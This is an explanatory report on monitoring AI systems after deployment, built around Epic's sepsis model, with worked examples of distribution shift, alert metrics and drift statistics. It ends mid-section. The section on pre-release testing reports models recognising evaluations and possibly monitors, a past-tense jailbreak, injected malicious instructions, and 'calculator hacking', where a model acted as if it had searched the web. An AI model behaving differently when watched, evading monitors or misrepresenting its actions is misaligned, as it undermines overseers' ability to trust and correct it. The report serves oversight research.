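# Monitoring AI Systems After Deployment: Robustness, Reproducibility and the Human Impact of Data

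## What monitoring after deployment is and why it is done

Monitoring after deployment means measuring an AI system while people are using it, to learn whether it still works as intended. Developers choose the data and tasks they test a system on before release, but not the patients, customers, attackers and software updates it encounters afterwards, and its performance can fall without anything visibly breaking. This problem arises for predictive models, which turn a record into a score; language models, which write text; and agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools.

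An AI system can perform worse after deployment than in its developer's tests. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic's own studies at three sites gave it an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, three outside studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 gave a pooled figure of 0.65. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites research on admitted patients in which the model, at its standard settings, caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Buyers could not have predicted these results from Epic's figures. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in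 *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest some reasons for the poor performance. The model took antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects infection already. Its developers had also judged it against a non-clinical definition of sepsis, and it may have worked less well when moved from one hospital to another.

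### What counts as monitoring

NIST, the US standards agency, gives the most careful definition of monitoring after deployment. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) count a system as deployed once it enters "at least partial working operation", so a pilot on one hospital ward qualifies. Monitoring is any measurement of the system from then on, whether continuous or periodic. The system includes the model, the data feeds and software around it, and the staff who act on its output. Rao and colleagues leave out statistics about the wider world, such as how many firms have adopted AI. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *Position*, a paper addressed to governments, want those included because a government needs to connect the use of AI with its effects across whole sectors. The narrower definition is more useful to someone who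 runs one particular system.

Rao and colleagues give three reasons for operators to monitor a system: to confirm that it works reliably under real conditions, to catch outputs that nobody foresaw, and to notice unexpected consequences of putting it into a new or changing setting. An example of such a consequence would be nurses learning to click past a sepsis model's alerts, even though the model was as accurate as ever.

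They also sort the work into six categories, which they admit overlap:

- Functionality: does the system still do its job? For the sepsis model, do sick patients still score higher than well ones?
- Operational: does the infrastructure hold up? Do the scores arrive every 15 minutes, as they should?
- Human factors: what passes between the system and its users, including the quality and transparency of its output.
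- Security: where attackers or misusers could get in.
- Compliance: whether the system keeps to laws, standards and guidelines.
- Large-scale impacts: wide downstream effects, which the authors tie to "human flourishing".

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation built these categories from a review of 87 papers and from three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by staff from at least ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. The report is good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but much weaker evidence of how common each difficulty is, because the organisers invited the guests at the two smaller workshops and took quotations from notes.

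Pre-release evaluation uses many of the same measurements as monitoring, but it takes place before anyone depends on the system, and the testers pick the inputs. An audit, usually done by somebody outside the team, examines a system against stated criteria and ends with a finding, whereas monitoring has no natural end. One workshop participant asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and Rao and colleagues list the question as open. One workable answer is that an auditor can audit the monitoring by reading the records, checking the thresholds and finding out whether anyone acted.

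Incident reporting starts with a harm that someone has already noticed and works backwards to its cause. Rao and colleagues treat it as one method of monitoring, but their participants pointed out that it is biased, because incidents tend to be recorded when they make the news. A model that misses two-thirds of sepsis cases may produce hardly any incident reports, since each miss looks like an ordinary hard diagnosis and the failure is visible only when someone counts the missed cases.

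### The basic measures

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, and Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. At each site they set the alert threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. For every 10,000 visits at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, roughly 350 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert on 835 of the 10,000, 210 with sepsis and 625 without.

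| Measure | Meaning | Emory, per 10,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of real cases that set off an alert | 210 of 350 = 0.60 |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that set off no alert | 9,025 of 9,650 = 0.94 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of alerts that are right | 210 of 835 = 0.25 |
| False alarm | An alert with no real case behind it | 625, or three for every correct alert |
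| AUROC | Chance that a random case scores higher than a random non-case | 0.90 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the ranking of patients over all possible thresholds, which is why it is popular and also why it can mislead. A ward works at one threshold. *Transforming sepsis management* makes this point, that clinical use requires sensitivity and PPV at the alert threshold as well. The four sites illustrate it. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, 0.92, and a PPV of 0.20. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUROC of only 0.85 and a PPV of 0.26. Much of the explanation is how common sepsis was, 1.8% of visits in Cleveland against 6.4% in Oregon. With *p* for that share,

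PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

When *p* is small, a low error rate among the many healthy patients still yields more false alarms than true ones.

These figures describe one system in one place over one period. Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs or surroundings differ from those in testing. Reliability is how dependably a system does its task over repeated runs and changing conditions, which is separate from its average score. Reproducibility is whether the same system gives the same result again from the same input and settings, whether its owner or an outsider runs it. The data life-cycle is the series of stages data passes through, from collection and labelling to storage, training, use, sharing and deletion.

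### The monitoring loop

Monitoring is a loop of signal, baseline, threshold, alarm, diagnosis and action. Suppose a hospital with Emory's figures wants to monitor its sepsis model.

The signal is whatever the team measures. Here, staff review 200 alerts a month and count how many were right. The baseline is the recorded figure they compare against, 25%, and it is useful only if the team also records how it was counted. Emory's 25% counts whole hospital visits. For the same model at the same threshold, the share of correct alerts is 4% if every 15-minute score is counted separately and checked for whether sepsis followed within four hours. A team that recorded the first number and later measured the second would wrongly conclude that the model had become much worse.

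The threshold is how far the signal can move before someone investigates. If the true rate is 25%, the team expects 50 correct alerts out of 200, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6. Counts from 38 to 62 are within normal chance variation. An alarm set to go off below 38 will go off in about one month in fifty even if the true rate hasn't changed. Reviewing only 50 alerts would take less work, but chance variation would then range from about 13% to 37%, and the team would miss a fall to 15% more often than not.

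Now suppose that one month only 28 of the 200 alerts are right, or 14%. The alarm sounds, so the team should investigate, but the alarm doesn't identify the cause. A laboratory may have changed its units, making the model's inputs meaningless. Or sepsis may have become half as common. In that case 10,000 visits would include 175 cases. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, the model would catch 105 of them and raise about 636 false alarms, which also gives a PPV of 14% even though nothing is wrong with the model. Diagnosis means telling these two causes apart. For that, the team has to know what happened to patients who set off no alert, which takes much more work than reviewing the ones who did.

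The action depends on the diagnosis. The team might repair the data feed, move the alert threshold, retrain the model, switch it off or leave it alone. Most of these actions change the system, so the old baseline no longer applies and the loop starts again.

### Why testing beforehand is not enough

The case for putting this much effort into monitoring depends largely on the claim that no test before release, however good, can replace it. The argument for that claim has four premises, and not all of them apply to every system.

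One reason to monitor AI systems after deployment is that tests cover a limited set of conditions, and the results depend on which ones. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the measured safety of language models differs by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, so a multiple-choice test alone can be misleading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites work in which people bypassed a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. The performance of predictive models also varies with conditions. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the Epic model needed an alert threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory.

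Secondly, conditions change after the test, whether through new users, new software or new attacks. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the security firm CrowdStrike's count of more than ninety organisations where attackers inserted malicious instructions into working AI tools during 2025. OpenAI has better evidence, because it follows single models over time. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. At the median, the rate of a given misbehaviour changed more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. The researchers caution that OpenAI was also editing the models' standing instructions during this time, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. But those edits are also changes that the earlier test did not cover.

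The third premise is that outputs vary. Language models typically give different answers to the same request, so a single trial has a 95% chance of missing a failure that occurs one time in twenty. This premise doesn't apply to the original sepsis model, a form of logistic regression that always returns the same score for the same record.

The last premise is that some models notice when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, a model considered whether it was being evaluated. Williams and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every kind of conventional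 test, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations, mostly based on obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

A model that can recognise a test when asked will not necessarily behave differently in it. The rates were also lower when the model was not asked. It reasoned explicitly about being tested in 1.2 to 26.8% of samples from tests of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) and in 0.018% of real conversations. The ability to recognise tests could also weaken monitoring, since a model that has it may be able to recognise a monitor too.

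The argument holds without the last two premises. If tests cover limited conditions and conditions change, a test result estimates performance under the conditions tested, at the time of testing, so a claim about next year requires a measurement next year. This applies to simple regression models as well as to agents.

One objection to monitoring is that better tests before release would make it unnecessary. Williams and colleagues have come closest to building such tests. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. Another model then graded the responses for misbehaviour. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Where a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly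 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a conventional set of difficult prompts. The new model classified the simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

This advance considerably weakens the first and last premises, but the method depends on monitoring. It starts from records of the previous model in use and ends by repeating the measurements after release to check the forecast, which was sometimes badly wrong. One example is "calculator hacking", first seen in GPT-5.1, in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can reduce, but they know the size of the error only because they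 measured again. Overall, the method was no more accurate than simply assuming that each misbehaviour would continue at the previous model's rate, and that rate also comes from monitoring.

Even with better engineering, old conversations cannot represent uses that do not exist yet, such as those that arrive with a new tool, and a simulation can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has roughly a one-in-ten chance of appearing at least once in a simulation of a million. Testing time is also short. Some testers told reporters for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they get far less of it before a release than they used to.

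Testing before deployment is still necessary because monitoring finds failures after people have encountered them, which is a poor way to discover catastrophic ones.

### What practitioners say is missing

The people NIST consulted agreed that monitoring is necessary, but they were much less sure how to do it. They had complaints about almost every step of the loop.

Participants described a lack of standards and vetted tools for monitoring. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one said. Rao and colleagues add that useful methods may already exist in other fields under other names. Part of the difficulty seems permanent, because a signal that makes sense for a sepsis model is no use for monitoring a customer-service chatbot. Participants also asked whether anyone had established baselines, and wanted agreement on how far a system could deviate from them before triggering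 a review. They disagreed about how often to measure ("Does continuous really mean continuous?").

The shortage of correct answers (labels) is probably the most serious of these gaps, because without them a team can see that a system has changed but not whether it has got worse. Labels often arrive late, cost a lot or never come. Wong and colleagues could apply clinical criteria to hospital records after the fact. Nobody has equivalent criteria for a chatbot's summary of a contract, so a person has to judge it by reading both documents, and human reviewers struggle to keep up as use grows. Logs of real use would help, but they would take away some of users' privacy. Even when an alarm works, a team may not know how to respond. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

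Many AI systems appear to go unmonitored after deployment. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites figures according to which fewer than half of organisations actively monitor their working AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse, and 9% of small firms do. Among AI-based medical tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, 9% include a plan for surveillance after deployment. These figures are second-hand, and having a plan does not mean carrying it out. The sepsis model suggests that an early version can stay in use when few people monitor it. By Epic's own count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

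## How conditions after deployment come to differ from those in testing

An unchanged model can start to make more mistakes, because its error rate also depends on the cases it receives. This cause is called distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. Some shifts do no harm, and the repair for a harmful one depends on what changed, so a monitoring team has to identify the change.

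### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* stand for the inputs a model receives, such as a patient's temperature and blood results, and *y* for the correct answer, such as whether the patient develops sepsis. The joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and it splits into factors in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) P(*x* | *y*).

P(*x*) is how common each set of inputs is, and P(*y* | *x*) is how likely each answer is for given inputs. P(*y*) is how common each answer is, and P(*x* | *y*) is what the inputs look like among cases that share an answer. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed. An office spam filter can run into all of them:

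- Covariate shift: P(*x*) changes and P(*y* | *x*) does not. The firm opens a branch in Madrid, and much more of its mail is in Spanish. Any given message is as likely to be spam as it was before, but the filter has had little practice with Spanish.
- Label shift: P(*y*) changes and P(*x* | *y*) does not. Spammers double their output without changing what they write.
- Concept shift: P(*y* | *x*) changes because the link between inputs and answer has changed. An employee takes over purchasing for a chain of pharmacies, and offers of cheap pills, which used to be spam, are now messages she needs to read.

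These categories overlap. By Bayes' theorem, P(*y* | *x*) = P(*x* | *y*) P(*y*) / P(*x*), so label shift changes P(*y* | *x*) too. When spam doubles, for example, a doubtful message is more likely to be spam than before. This change follows a known rule, so a team that knows the new P(*y*) can correct the filter's probabilities without retraining it. No such rule exists for the pharmacy buyer, so somebody has to go through her mail and label it again.

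Concept shift is also the hardest kind to notice. Statistical tests on the inputs can detect a change in P(*x*), but the relationship between inputs and correct answers can change while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Detecting that change requires correct answers for the new inputs.

### Broken data feeds and new sites

Sometimes only the way data is recorded changes, while the patients stay the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, lists such changes in technology among the common causes of failure. Its supplement describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. The model's performance dropped suddenly when the hospital switched its data software from CareVue to MetaVision, which recorded the same measurements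 slightly differently. After researchers changed how the data entered the model, it worked with either product.

From statistics alone, that failure would look like covariate and concept shift together, since both P(*x*) and P(*y* | *x*) had changed for the recorded inputs. Checking a few records against the original measurements would show that the fault lay in the feed. Other cases are harder to classify. The same supplement describes a newer, more sensitive blood test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. The old test was positive almost exclusively in heart attacks, whereas the new one is positive in a variety of conditions. The recorded results are all correct, but a positive result no longer means what it did in the model's training data, so this is a concept shift caused by a change in laboratory testing.

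Conditions can differ between places as well as over time. When a system moves to a new site, all the factors can change at once, along with the equipment and staff, and the site has no past record of its own to use as a baseline. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that the system's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, fell from 0.831 in the training setting to 0.653 at a Vietnamese hospital. Abnormal X-rays made up 48.4% of the training set and 27.9% of the hospital's test set.

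Part of that fall would have happened even if the system had read X-rays as well as before, because F1 drops when abnormal X-rays are rarer. If the system classified 84% of abnormal and 84% of normal X-rays correctly, and the first test had the same mix as the training set, the new mix alone would lower F1 to about 0.75. The researchers offer two possible explanations for the rest. Many of the missed cases had broken ribs or collarbones, which appeared in only 0.46% of the training examples. The hospital's radiologists also had clinical information about their patients, so they may have reached the "correct" answers differently.

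### Why large shifts can be harmless and small ones harmful

A harmful shift is one that raises the error rate beyond a tolerance set in advance. The overall error rate is the sum of P(*x*) × *e*(*x*), where *e*(*x*) is the error rate among cases with inputs *x*, and covariate shift changes only the weights P(*x*). For example, a model that is wrong about 2% of ordinary patients and 30% of frail ones has an overall error rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8% in a hospital where 10% of patients are frail. If a merger replaces half the ordinary patients with people from another region, and the model is wrong about 2% of them too, this large shift does no harm because the error rate stays at 4.8%. A new geriatric ward that raises the frail share from 10% to 20% changes the intake far less but raises the error rate to 7.6%.

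Much also depends on which inputs the model relies on, and these may not be the ones a doctor would look at. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of a commercial melanoma detector whose specificity differed by up to 40% depending on surgical pen marks on the skin. They also cite research in which the time a laboratory test was ordered mattered more to a predictive model than the result, for up to 86% of the tests. A hospital that starts ordering those tests routinely for everyone could make such a model less accurate, even if its patients are no sicker.

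The amount of visible change is therefore a poor guide to harm, as two studies of sepsis models over time illustrate. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained models on intensive care patients admitted to a Boston hospital in 2008–2010 and tested them on later patients. By 2017–2019, the average age in the sepsis group had risen from 62 to 63 and the sepsis rate had fallen from 12.7% to 10.6%, although the racial mix had changed more. The old sepsis model's AUROC was 0.090 below that of a model trained on the recent patients. The researchers estimated that the shift would lead to one extra missed case among 100 admissions, 11 of them with sepsis. The models that predicted death deteriorated less over the same years, so whether a shift is harmful also depends on the task.

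In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) followed sepsis models at two German hospitals through the COVID-19 pandemic, when one would expect a severe shift. AUROC changed by no more than about 0.01 at either hospital, and the researchers report no deterioration. At one hospital, though, the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while about 1.7% of patients had sepsis in each year. Even if the model caught every case, only about 14% of its alerts could have been right in 2018 and about 10% in 2021. The rise began before the pandemic, and the researchers link it to the growing number of observations in patient records. They found no significant loss in the model's net benefit for decisions, but the staff who answered the extra alerts might have judged the model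 less favorably.

### How prevalence changes the value of an alert

Label shift is easy to mistake for a failing model, for example when an alarm with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.94 is moved from a setting where 7% of patients have the condition to one where 2% do.

| Per 1,000 patients | 7% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 70 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 42 | 12 |
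| False alarms | 56 | 59 |
| PPV | 43% | 17% |
| Missed cases | 28 | 8 |
| All mistakes | 84 | 67 |

The model is identical in both columns. An alert multiplies the odds that a patient has the condition by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.60 / 0.06 = 10. When 7% of patients have the condition, an alert raises the odds from 7:93 to 70:93, a probability of 43%. When 2% have it, an alert is just as informative, but it raises the odds from 2:98 to 20:98, a probability of 17%.

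Whether this shift counts as harmful depends on which measure of error the team tracks. The share of alerts that are wrong rises from 57% to 83%, which nurses would notice. The overall error rate falls from 8.4% to 6.7%, because there are fewer cases to miss. A team that sets a tolerance without naming the measure could record this shift as an improvement.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed when prevalence changes. In real hospitals they often don't, as Epic's sepsis model demonstrates.

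### Version 1 at the University of Michigan

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls Epic's sepsis model perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

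In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, University of Michigan researchers tested that version on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. The AUROC was 0.63. Sepsis was as common here as in the left-hand column above, where 43% of alerts were right, so low prevalence does not explain the lower share of correct alerts. An alert from version 1 only about doubled the odds of sepsis.

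In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports that Epic disputed the result. The company said that the threshold was low, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. The choice of threshold doesn't explain the poor AUROC, which covers all thresholds, and a higher threshold would have missed even more than the two-thirds of cases that the model already missed. Epic made a better point about the 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time, since an alarm is meant to find such patients. The hospital would have had to look at 38 flagged patients to find each of them.

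In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap between Epic's 0.76–0.83 and the team's 0.63 to different definitions of sepsis, rather than to a shift between sites. Epic's developers had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis". On this account, the patients and the model could have been much the same, with only *y* differing.

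Two other studies, which Dutta and colleagues cite, support Singh. One tested version 1 against diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. The other found that the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began. But Michigan differed from Epic's three health systems in its patients and in the years covered, so some real shift may also have contributed. Rescoring the Michigan records with Epic's definition would separate the effect of the definition from the effect of the shift.

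### The pandemic and the switched-off alert

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis alerts. In a letter, Finlayson and colleagues attribute the decision to spurious alerts caused by changes in patients' demographics during the COVID-19 pandemic, and add that the shift "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". The first explanation describes covariate shift and the second concept shift. One of the letter's authors chaired the committee that made the decision, so the letter is good evidence of what the committee believed, but it contains no measurements.

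In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, allowing at most one per patient per day. For two months before the first COVID-19 case, 9 or 10% of patients set off an alert on a given day. Three weeks after it, the share was 21%. By then, daily alerts had risen by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients had dropped by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634.

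The researchers say that cancelled operations and sicker remaining patients can explain the higher share. But cancellations alone could have raised it only to 14% (953 of 6,634), even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker or whose symptoms resembled sepsis, which are different kinds of shift. If patients with a given score were as likely to have sepsis as before, P(*y* | *x*) was unchanged, and the additional alerts correctly reflected sicker patients. If they were less likely to have it, a given score indicated a lower risk than before. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their evidence does not distinguish between these two shifts.

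Even with accuracy figures, any judgment of the alerts would depend on the choice of *y*. COVID-19 can cause organ failure, so an alert might correctly indicate that an infection was damaging a patient's organs even though the patient did not have the bacterial infection that the hospital's sepsis routine was designed to treat.

Accounts also differ on how final the decision was. Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decommissioned the model, while Wong, Cao and colleagues write that the hospital paused the alerts after nurses complained. "Paused" seems more accurate, because version 1 was triggering alerts at Michigan again before version 2 replaced it in 2024.

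### Ten hospitals behind one average

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for version 1, but the 11 site-level results behind it ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Nearly all of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance (I² = 99.7%). Nine of the results come from one study of a hospital network and the other two from the University of Michigan, so the average represents a narrow sample of the hundreds of hospitals that installed the model.

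In the nine-hospital study, AUROC was 0.54 at a hospital where 12% of patients had sepsis and 0.72 at one where 4% did. Prevalence alone cannot explain this difference, because AUROC does not depend on how common cases are. The hospitals must also differ in P(*x* | *y*) or in the link between inputs and answer. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, which would mean that patients without sepsis at those hospitals look more like patients with it.

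The study ran from January 2020 to June 2022, so nine of the 11 results behind the average come from the pandemic. Comparing 0.65 with Epic's own figures therefore combines the effects of a different site, a different period and possibly a different definition, and pooling cannot separate them.

In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded that the studies mostly cover first-generation models. The company pointed out that its current sepsis model has built-in localisation, which lets each hospital tune it on its own past patients. All the sepsis results in the meta-analysis do come from version 1.

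### Version 2 and local tuning

In their 2026 study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues also ran version 1 on the same patients. Its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for the tuned version 2, which did better at every site and threshold.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Sepsis that began in the emergency department | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | PPV at that score |
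|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from local tuning. Epic had also replaced the regression with a more flexible type of model, and all four sites tuned it before use, so they provide no untuned version to compare. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested an untuned version 2 at three hospitals around Boston and found an AUROC of 0.86 by a similar method, in the middle of the tuned range. The patients were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the gain did not require tuning.

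Tuning did not make the sites alike. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would catch well under 60% of its sepsis cases. Sepsis was slightly more common at Michigan than at Emory, so about 30% of Michigan's alerts would have been correct if its specificity had matched Emory's. In fact 13% were correct, and label shift, a change only in how common sepsis is, cannot explain the difference.

A possible explanation from the table is that the model is better at recognising infections patients arrive with than infections that already very ill patients develop in hospital. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern in a single health system, where the AUROC for sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital's overall AUROC would probably fall if more of its patients were in intensive care and fewer in the emergency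 department, even if the model's performance in each unit stayed the same.

Another explanation is the laboratory routine. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If these patients counted as missed, the nominal sensitivity of 60% would fall to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. A hospital could narrow that gap by running blood counts sooner, without changing the model.

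### How the definition and the unit of analysis change the verdict

Most of these comparisons involve different patients, but Dutta and colleagues kept the patients and scores the same and changed only the definition of sepsis. They ran a locally tuned version 2 during 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024, without showing its scores to doctors. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (5,832 cases), the most common definition in research and the one Epic trained the model on. It was 0.94 under SEP-1 (2,366 cases), the basis of US hospital quality reporting, and 0.85 under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition (3,881 cases).

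Changing the definition alone moved the AUROC by 0.09, almost as much as the whole difference between the four health systems in the table. The PPV also depended on the definition, and was highest under Sepsis-3, at 11.4%, and no more than 6.8% under the other two. A hospital that changes its definition between two measurements will see an apparent shift in performance caused only by the new definition. Sepsis-3 is also a flawed measure because it counts only patients for whom doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders.

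The unit of analysis matters even more. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the same 31,951 hospital stays in two ways. Counting each stay once gave the AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, or six false alerts for every true one. Checking the model's predictions hour by hour against whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUROC of 0.62 and a PPV of 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

They argue that evaluating the model by stay makes it look better than it is. For a patient who develops sepsis, that method uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and leaves out any false alerts earlier in the stay. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the entire stay. Patients without sepsis typically left within hours, so they had little time to set off a false alert, while those with sepsis stayed for about a week. Hour-by-hour results also depend on choices such as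 how far ahead to look. Wong and colleagues, who pooled individual predictions differently, got 0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour window.

Counting by stay suits a hospital that wants a daily watchlist of patients at risk, but the hour-by-hour figure is much closer to what a nurse experiences when she has to decide whether to act on an alert.

Many hospitals also mute further alerts for some hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommend this because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. An early false alert had often silenced a later, correct alert for a patient who developed sepsis. A hospital that mutes alerts therefore needs to measure the model's performance with muting switched on.

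## Detecting a change in the inputs

Correct answers are often late or missing. *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* points out that medical staff might have to follow patients for years to get them. But the inputs are available immediately, so a monitor can compare a recent batch with a baseline sample, such as the training data, and raise an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. The alarm is evidence of a distribution shift, but the shift may not be harmful.

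### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring and is easy to compute by hand. The team divides an input into groups and compares each group's share of the baseline, *q*, with its share of recent records, *p*:

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* / *q*).

Suppose a hospital's patients have become older:

| Age band | Baseline | Recent | *p* − *q* | ln(*p* / *q*) | Contribution |
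|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| 50 to 69 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 and over | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.063 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) traces to Lewis the customary reading that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value above 0.25 means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper limit at 0.2. With either upper limit, 0.063 indicates no substantial change.

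The change could still be harmful. If the model is wrong about 2% of the youngest patients, 4% of the middle group and 15% of the oldest, its overall error rate rises from 5.2% to 6.5%, a quarter more mistakes. If the youngest and oldest groups swapped error rates, the same change in ages would lower the overall rate from 9.1% to 7.8%. The PSI is 0.063 in both cases because the formula doesn't include the model's error rate for each group.

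The customary levels are also the same for every sample size, although small samples vary more by chance. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) builds on earlier work that turned the PSI into a statistical test. If nothing has changed and the baseline is large, the PSI times the number of recent records approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are groups. With three age bands and 200 recent patients, the PSI exceeds 0.030 by chance only 5% of the time, so a PSI of 0.063 is good evidence of a real change. With ten groups and 50 recent records, the PSI averages 0.18 even when nothing has changed.

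A single small group can also dominate the PSI, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns. For example, a group that grows from 0.5% to 8% of records contributes 0.21 by itself. If a group is empty in one sample, the PSI is infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure, has an upper limit and so stays finite, but it is less sensitive.

### Four other ways to compare

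The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does not require sorting values into groups. For every value, it compares the share of baseline records at or below that value with the share of recent records, and the test statistic is the largest gap. In the age example, 50% of baseline patients and 40% of recent ones are under 50, a gap of 0.10. With 10,000 baseline patients and 200 recent ones, a gap above about 0.097 arises by chance 5% of the time, so the gap of 0.10 only just counts as a change.

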